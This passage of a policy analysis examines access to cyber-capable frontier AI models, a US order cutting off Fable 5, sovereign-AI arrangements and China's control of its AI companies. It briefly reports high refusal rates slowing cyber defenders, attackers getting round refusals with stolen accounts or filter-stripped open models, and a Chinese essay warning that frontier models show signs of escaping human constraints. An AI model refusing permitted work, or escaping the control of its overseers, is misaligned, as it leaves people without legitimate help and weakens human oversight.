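Organisations without access to Mythos still benefit when a partner repairs software they use. A small clinic, for example, can get a safer version of Firefox without using Mythos. But the clinic doesn't get this benefit for software that no partner maintains, and it may face a new danger if it installs updates slowly. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model can help them work out how to exploit it against anyone who hasn't updated.

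Restrictions can also slow down the defenders they are supposed to help. By August, many defenders had run into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers can avoid these refusals by stealing an approved account or using an open-weight model with its filters removed.

Chosen companies gain a commercial advantage as well. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists security firms, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, that use its cyber models in their products or services. Smaller organisations can benefit indirectly through these firms, but a rival security firm that OpenAI turns down must compete without the same tools. When the government helps to choose, the advantage becomes political too. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets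 a head start. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk without giving hackers much help.

Independent researchers' access falls furthest short of what they need. Academics without an approved organisation can't normally apply for Daybreak Red, so they can't easily check OpenAI's claims about its strongest cyber models. RUSI found that some security researchers didn't know what kind of access they had received, and noted that developers and regulators had no shared definition of "sufficient" access for outside testers. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own figures, which can be hard to check, as Garrity's difficulties show.

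### A hospital supplier goes through the layers

An imaginary German company with 400 employees makes software for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients in 300 hospitals. It has four security engineers and wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

A German company passes Anthropic's location check because Germany is a supported country. A Chinese medical group owns 30 percent of its shares, which is below Anthropic's limit. If the group bought another 25 percent, the company would lose all access to Claude, even for ordinary office work.

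A company that makes pumps for hospitals can buy GPT-6.2 Astra like anyone else and use it to review code. With Daybreak Blue, it would also get fewer refusals when using GPT-6 Sol to study malware. To prove that an attacker could take over a pump, it would probably need Daybreak Red. Businesses can apply for Red, but OpenAI might doubt that a team of four could use it safely. If OpenAI approved the application, the engineers could test their own pumps. They would need a hospital's explicit permission to test its network, and could not offer the model to hospitals as part of their product.

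The company probably could not join Glasswing. If each hospital used the pumps on 20,000 patients a year, an attack could affect 6 million people, far fewer than the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most partners. The company could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes certain safeguards for approved security work. Anthropic plans to extend the program to models like Mythos. The company could not easily ask to become a trusted partner of the US government, because the government has published no way to apply. Its remaining option is to pay a security firm in OpenAI's network to run the model and share the results.

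Suppose the ordinary model finds 240 possible flaws and the company can spare two engineers. If each flaw takes one engineer half a day to check, the pair needs 60 working days. If 40 flaws are serious and each takes one engineer five days to repair and test, the fixes take another 100 working days. The whole job takes nearly eight months, before any hospital installs an update. A stronger model that found 60 more flaws would add to the engineers' work unless it also did much of the checking and repair. This company would gain more from two extra engineers than from a place in Glasswing.

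## How far can other countries secure AI access of their own?

For more than two weeks in June 2026, a US government order cut off access to Fable 5 both in the United States and abroad. Foreign governments, banks and hospitals lost the model regardless of their contracts with Anthropic. The shutdown strengthened the case for sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country can keep using and governing without the consent of another state or a foreign company. Suppliers use the term loosely, and a foreign government may still be able to shut down a product sold as sovereign.

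### What makes an AI system sovereign?

A buyer can break the idea into five parts and check each one:

- **Data:** in which country are the prompts, files and logs stored?
- **Law:** which country's courts can punish the operator for disobeying an order?
- **Chips:** who owns the machines, and who can repair or replace them?
- **Weights:** does anyone in the country hold a copy of the model and have the right to run it?
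- **Updates:** can local staff correct, retrain or replace the model without its developer?

Suppliers offer local data storage most readily, but it gives little protection on its own. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. In June 2025 a senior executive at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. To reduce this exposure, France's strictest cloud security label, SecNumCloud, limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent of the operator.

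An operator that holds the weights can keep a model running but may not be able to repair it. Repairs take suitable data, spare chips and engineers who know how to train models. A government could check much of this by disconnecting a data centre from all foreign networks for a week and seeing which services stop. The test would miss slower problems, such as a broken chip that nobody can replace.

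### Chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can turn a global network against other countries. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most users already are. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can read what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

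One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after US pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

Access to a hosted AI model is even easier to cut off. The United States needed European help to cut Iran off from SWIFT, but in June the Commerce Department needed only one letter to one American company. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman compared American control of frontier models with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. He wrote that foreign customers must choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, most of which are open models from China.

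The June order was clumsy because it cut off Americans too, but a future order could be more precise. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company could check nationality reliably, an order against foreigners would no longer hurt American businesses, and a president would have less reason to lift it quickly.

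### How allies responded

Two days after the order, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

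Politicians in several countries called for more independence. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, cites as examples Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties in France and the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported similar alarm in Britain and Canada, though many of the speakers avoided blaming the United States directly.

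The order overshadowed the G7 summit, which opened in Evian, France, three days later. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think-tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, and the partners could be countries or companies.

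Macron argued that broad access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. But the G7 summit's joint statement only asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

When Commerce loosened the order on 26 June, American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that two American companies, Cisco and the security firm Dragos, still had the earlier Mythos Preview, while the order had shut out ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had started using Mythos 5 or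 had only agreed terms with Anthropic.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September and already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to verified organisations on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it, BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access to Mythos 5. The Next Web had argued in June that Europe needed to go through Washington, not Anthropic, to regain access to the model. Both may be right, because Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department to work with the government on releases.

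Some observers think Europeans have misread the episode. An IAPP analysis argues that the order was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and that it covered foreigners because export law was the only one available. This is plausible, since French and American users lost access to the models at the same time. But a hospital in Lyon would lose its software whether or not anyone in Washington meant to harm France, so the explanation offers it little reassurance.

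### One order, four arrangements

Suppose the US government bars American companies from providing AI models to all foreign users for two years. The table compares four ways a foreign health service might run its AI tools. The last column assumes the government also stops exports of AI chips.

| Arrangement | Day one | After two years | After two years without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model in a US cloud | Stops | Still off | Still off |
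| US model in a local "sovereign cloud" | Stops, unless the weights are on site | At best, a two-year-old model | The same old model on ageing machines |
| Open-weight model on imported chips | Keeps working | Newer models, if anyone publishes them | Newer models on fewer machines |
| Domestic model on imported chips | Keeps working | Newer models from the domestic developer | New models more slowly, as training and users compete for chips |

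In the first arrangement, a customer loses every model the order covers. The June order covered only two, so less powerful Claude models such as Opus 4.8 kept working. A hospital using one of those to summarise letters would not have noticed any change.

The second arrangement is the hardest to judge from marketing material. Many "sovereign" services store customers' data locally but send requests to a model elsewhere, and these would stop at once if access were cut off. Others keep the model's weights on local machines with no outside connection. Google began selling its Gemini models in this form in 2025. The developer could not switch off such a copy remotely, just as Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

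A local copy could still stop working for legal reasons. The developer's licence might end, and American export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. A German operator with an office in New York might turn the model off to avoid prosecution. If the operator kept running it, it would receive no new versions and perhaps no security fixes for the underlying cloud software. After two years without fixes, a hospital would be storing patient records on a system whose weaknesses attackers had had plenty of time to study.

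An open-weight model on machines the health service owns would be unaffected on the first day. The chips would keep working too, as far as anyone has shown. Nvidia, which designs most of them, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch, though some members of Congress wanted to require location tracking in exported chips.

The longer-term problem is capacity. Suppose the service owns 1,000 chips, 5 percent fail each year and no replacements arrive. After two years, about 900 would still work. If demand doubled each year, the service would by then need 4,000 chips and could handle less than a quarter of the work. But if newer open models also halved the computing needed for each task every year, it would need only 1,000 chips and would fall about 10 percent short. A country cut off from chips would therefore depend heavily on others continuing to publish better models.

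A domestic model has an advantage if other companies stop publishing their models, because its developer can train a successor. The developer can also fix a fault in days without asking anyone. As long as other companies keep publishing, though, the domestic model may be worse than one the country could download for free. A government that funded its own model would then be paying mostly for protection in case publication stops, and for staff who know how to build the next model.

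### What governments have built

Most programmes outside the United States and China aim for the third or fourth arrangement and spend much of their money on data centres that use American-designed chips.

In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It also wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Stargardter reported that by mid-June 2026 the Commission had proposed laws to build up European cloud, AI and chip companies, and that critics thought Europe was years behind its American rivals. RUSI lists a Cloud and AI Development Act and a strategy for open-source tools among the proposals. The European Parliament and member governments must approve such laws before they take effect.

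Europe's main AI developer is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Mistral had already announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. A French ministry that runs a Mistral model there would satisfy most of the five checks, but it would still depend on an American company for replacement chips. After the June order, French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, The Next Web reported.

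In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. In June 2026, RUSI reported that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The word "fully" is hard to justify unless the group also has a British source of chips.

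India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. By late 2025 the programme had secured about 38,000 chips, which researchers and start-ups could rent at subsidised prices. It also gave the start-up Sarvam computing time to train a model for Indian languages. An Indian company has already lost access to foreign software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara sued. A country that prepares only for orders from Washington may therefore be overlooking the risk from sanctions imposed by other governments.

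The Gulf states have planned on a far larger scale. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI and its partners would build 1 gigawatt of it, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting rules.

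The Emirates also has its own open-weight models, Falcon, so it could keep some services going if American companies left. But the chips arrive in stages under American licences, so a government waiting for its next shipment would think carefully before annoying Washington, even if it owned every machine already installed.

Countries with smaller budgets mostly adapt models that others have published. RUSI mentions Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore can run and change those models without anyone's permission, but it has no say in whether Alibaba publishes newer ones.

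### What the United States offers

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology instead. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government's lenders and diplomats can support the packages it selects. In each proposal, the companies must name their target markets and say who would own and operate the data centres. They must also comply with export controls and rules on end users.

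Governments can also seek AI access through a commercial programme, OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI launched in May 2025. The company offered to help them build local data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, including its sites in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the US government.

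These offers give a country things it would struggle to build quickly, including the best available models, nearby computing power and people who know how to run it, but they do much less to give it control over them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised local data centres and products but did not promise copies of the model weights that a government could keep if the relationship broke down. A package from one group of suppliers also puts chips, cloud and models under the same foreign law, so one order could cut off all three.

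A buyer could ask for better terms, such as owning the chips outright, hiring a local operator and requiring that the data centre can run an open-weight model as a backup. The supplier would probably accept the first two more readily than the third, because a backup would make it easier for the buyer to leave. According to Froman, the American government wants allies to depend on its technology but worries about sharing the most powerful parts with them.

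Companies can promise to resist a shutdown. RUSI notes that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. The pledge is useful, but a court case takes time, and the June order took effect the same evening. Microsoft has also said it will keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. On the first day of a shutdown, these copies would help more than a lawsuit if the partners had practised running the software.

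### Is mutual dependence safer?

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal". No country covers the whole supply chain. The United States designs the leading AI chips, but Taiwan manufactures most of them, South Korea makes much of their memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. On this view, Europeans should make sure that the Americans need them too. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a gentler version of the argument at the G7, where she spoke of the "complementary strengths" of American models and European industry as a leading market, according to The National (2026).

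Mutual dependence has restrained Washington before. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce, and the United States suspended for one year a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions on listed Chinese companies to many of their subsidiaries. American factories needed the rare earths quickly, and China was willing to accept the economic damage of withholding them.

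Allies would find that harder to copy. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing machines in American factories, production would suffer over weeks or months, while a hosted model can become unavailable in an evening. ASML also makes a crucial part of its most advanced machines in San Diego, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. The allies would also be threatening the country that guarantees much of their defence. Britain did not get an exemption in June, despite its leading AI testing institute and close intelligence ties with the United States.

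The German Marshall Fund also argues that no export-control regime for frontier AI can work without the countries that control parts of the chip industry. That is reasonable for chips, but the June order on hosted models required no foreign cooperation. Allies have leverage over the hardware that American companies will need in a few years, but very little over models already running in the United States.

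A country's costs depend on how much independence it wants. The Commission's plan implies a price of about €40,000 per chip, so a reserve of 1,000 chips would cost roughly €40 million, a hundredth of the price of one gigafactory. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second and sat idle two-thirds of the time, the reserve could generate about 29 billion tokens a day, enough for nearly 290,000 officials to use 100,000 each. Electricity and staff would cost extra, and the number of tokens would depend on the size of the model. Still, a medium-sized country could probably afford to keep its most important public services running on an open model.

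The reserve would not replace Mythos for defending a power grid against hackers with an equally capable model. For that work, a country needs access to a frontier model or a very capable open one. The German Marshall Fund thinks Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

It expects Europe to move in stages, using its own systems for national security data and American ones for most commercial work. Intelligence agencies have already started. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. Starting with security services makes sense because they have the most to lose from a shutdown or a leak, and few enough users to retrain.

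Some independence also strengthens a country's position when it and its foreign suppliers depend on each other. Europe's large market gives it influence only if European customers could plausibly buy elsewhere. A ministry that has tested a backup can credibly threaten to leave an American supplier if the terms get worse. Even a modest national model may therefore help a country negotiate terms for a better foreign one.

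### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted the signing of a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The lists probably differ because the text stayed open to new endorsements.

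*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. So none of the governments best placed to cut off access to a frontier model signed.

Developers made their firmest promises about safety inside their own companies. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signers agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

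The wording on incidents is weaker. The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines or penalties.

The declaration offers very little on access. Its opening sentence calls for advanced AI that is "widely available to all", but none of its commitments obliges a company to keep serving foreign customers or a government to warn its allies before a shutdown. It also does not establish a list of trusted partners like the one the G7 discussed in June.

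Countries that cannot test frontier models themselves could benefit from the published results. A regulator in Sierra Leone could use them to compare several models before a ministry bought one, instead of relying on the seller's claims. But governments and developers would probably treat detailed findings about hacking as sensitive, so the repository may leave out the kind of evidence that led to the June order.

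## How does China's government direct its AI companies?

Many countries that want to depend less on American AI run Chinese models, so the Chinese government's power over the country's AI developers matters well beyond China. Most of those developers are private companies. Officials direct them with published rules, state money, and unpublished instructions that outsiders learn about mostly from unnamed sources.

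### Registration before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require this of services that could influence public opinion. The company tests its model against a state standard and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Provincial and national officials then review the file and try the model themselves.

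The standard published in February 2024 required at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also required at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5 percent of these. A company therefore couldn't pass with a model that avoided politics altogether.

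By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. For services offered to the public, registration works much more like a licence than the American review does, because it has a published standard, a known gatekeeper and penalties that include suspension.

Registration mainly controls what a model tells the public. But in November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

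On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Neither the essay nor the announcement requires developers to do anything yet. China's cabinet, the State Council, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025, so the law could still take years.

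### Adoption targets and state money

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't order private companies to buy AI. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to meet the targets, and local governments pay part of the cost. Shanghai, for example, announced 1 billion yuan in vouchers that firms could spend on computing, models and data. MLex's *China plans AI manufacturing drive spanning chips, open source* describes a further plan for industry for 2026–2030.

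In July 2026 an industry ministry official said that AI use had passed 30 percent among major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the US Census figures, which include small firms. Adoption targets are easy to meet with a chatbot that hardly anyone uses, and local officials have good reason to count generously.

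The state also invests in AI companies. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and several city funds have bought stakes in Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Even a small stake can bring influence. In 2021, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The seat gives officials information and a voice inside the company, though one director can't outvote the other two.

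Regulators can also open the stock market to companies they favour. Moore Threads, an AI chip designer, won fast-track approval to list its shares despite losing 4.5 billion yuan over three years (Caixin Global, *Business Brief Sept 29*, 2025). But some leading developers have plenty of private money. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

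### Which chips to buy

Little of the government's guidance on chips is public. In July 2025, the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Most other accounts come from the press. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete.

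Such instructions are easier to enforce when the state pays for the data centre, but domestic chips may still not be good enough. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025. After repeated technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

Officials have also considered controlling exports of chip designs. In July 2026 they asked companies whether overseas manufacturers such as TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft rules published in October would instead make licences easier to get for chips produced abroad, though they would restrict exports of some chip-design technology.

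### Keeping technology and staff in China

In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models. In China, much of this was still under discussion. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. One source said officials had also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

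The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was narrower. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue, which has separate lists of prohibited and restricted technologies. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a separate approval process, according to CSET's *China Export Control Catalog July 2025*. The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive national data, and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

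Large models would fall on the restricted list if they used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), or ranked in the global top ten for capability. Stan takes these thresholds from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft names no models, but according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

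The form of access matters as much as the model's size. Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia wants a Chinese model that is on the restricted list. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would treat its options differently:

- **An app or API:** outside the controls.
- **A copy on the developer's own cloud in Indonesia:** eligible for easier licensing.
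- **A copy on the hospital's servers:** subject to restriction.
- **Weights already public:** outside the controls. A new open release could qualify for automatic licensing.

Public comments were open until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received rights to publish models and license them abroad. This suggests registration was not a serious obstacle for them, although a state-linked account has reason to choose encouraging examples.

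Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry justified the draft partly by the danger that attackers could use AI to generate malicious code. The article also says the revision targets no particular country. Chan reported that the ministry also wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

The government restricts people's travel through both public rules and private instructions. Since 15 September 2026, published regulations have let officials bar citizens from leaving China for breaking export-control rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to travel abroad even if nobody accuses them of breaking a rule. Officials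 have recently extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, though it isn't clear how many families this affects.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Engineers in Beijing developed an early version, and in mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*.

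China's security review covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country, so it can apply to a deal in which an American company, Meta, buys a Singaporean one, Manus. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that investors must file before taking control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control includes material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even without a majority of the shares. The NDRC and the commerce ministry lead the review, which has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days and can run longer in special cases. They can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, they can order the parties to undo it.

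On 27 April 2026 the review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it. Its one-sentence announcement, reproduced in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers thinks this wording may mean that officials looked at the technology, staff and history together, wherever the company was registered. Manus also still had active affiliates in Beijing, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026).

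TechNode also reported claims that the parties had not made the required filings on technology and data exports. Officials have published no such finding. The commerce ministry said in January that it would look at export, data and overseas-investment rules, but the authorities have confirmed applying only the security review.

The government's power over people may help explain why two foreign companies obeyed. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Manus executives faced restrictions on leaving China during the review. Meta also earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers. The companies could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final.

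*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had created since the sale. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the founders were back in control by September, but that the final ownership was unsettled and Tencent might become the largest shareholder. Although the order could reverse the sale, it could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned about the product.

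The decision means founders cannot assume that moving a finished Chinese product to Singapore puts it beyond Beijing's reach. It could also hurt China, because a founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave before developing anything. Bloomberg concluded that travel limits could also push ambitious specialists to emigrate early in their careers. Regulators are also trying to keep companies' legal structures at home. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* describes how the securities regulator encourages firms to list the mainland company itself in Hong Kong instead of an offshore parent.

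### Use by officials and the armed forces

Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks of the January 2025 release of its reasoning model, R1. In February, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" for tasks such as checking documents and sorting residents' requests. Detailed central guidance followed that autumn, when the national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical specifications for models used in government, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

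Procurement records give a partial view of the Chinese military's use of AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The military therefore buys from a wide range of private firms, although the published awards leave out secret purchases and don't show whether the systems worked.

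Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These mentions are weak evidence that DeepSeek itself works for the army, because any contractor can build a military product on its published weights without asking the company.

### Open weights as policy

Chinese developers had commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that American chip controls and tighter access to finance led them to focus on efficient computing and large user bases, and that many kept their models open to attract users. The government then made openness a theme of its diplomacy. Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing at the 2026 World AI Conference.

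Chinese open models have clearly spread abroad, where developers now build products and national programmes on them. The industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, but that is a poor measure of users because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times.

Publishing a model gives China influence but reduces its control over the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Neither DeepSeek nor the CAC could stop it. The government could still influence foreign users by asking developers to withhold later models. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them for domestic use. A journal of China's supreme court published a summary of the proposal, which is not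 government policy.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This is weak evidence of a change in state policy, because Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Alibaba also sells cloud services, and it earns more when customers can't run its best model elsewhere. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the new registration duty had begun. Still, the October draft gives developers a reason to prefer hosted access, which needs no export licence. The evidence of a change would be stronger if several developers that normally publish their best models stopped doing so.

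### Is there a single plan?

Chinese agencies broadly agree that they want wide use of AI, less dependence on American chips, and control over political content and sensitive technology. In 2026 several tightened their rules within months of one another. The evidence that they coordinate closely in practice is weaker.

Different agencies control content, investment, exports and share listings, and their goals can conflict. The commerce ministry was discussing limits on open models around the time Xi was promoting openness abroad, and the October draft dropped or softened some of the ideas discussed in July. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a September report that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's most successful developers, had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

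Local governments compete for the same industries. Many built data centres during the AI boom, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that much of the new capacity stood idle. That July, Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that local governments were not simply carrying out one national plan.

Private firms have also surprised the state. DeepSeek became a national champion without the government having picked it, and Manus left for Singapore months before Beijing intervened. The government seems better at supporting successful companies and stopping particular deals than at picking which companies will succeed. That is still considerable power, because founders can't predict when officials will use it.

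### China and the United States compared

The table compares who held each control right in the two countries in early December 2026.

| Control right | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permitted uses | Developers for most customers; the Pentagon demands all lawful uses | The state sets content rules for public services; developers set other terms |
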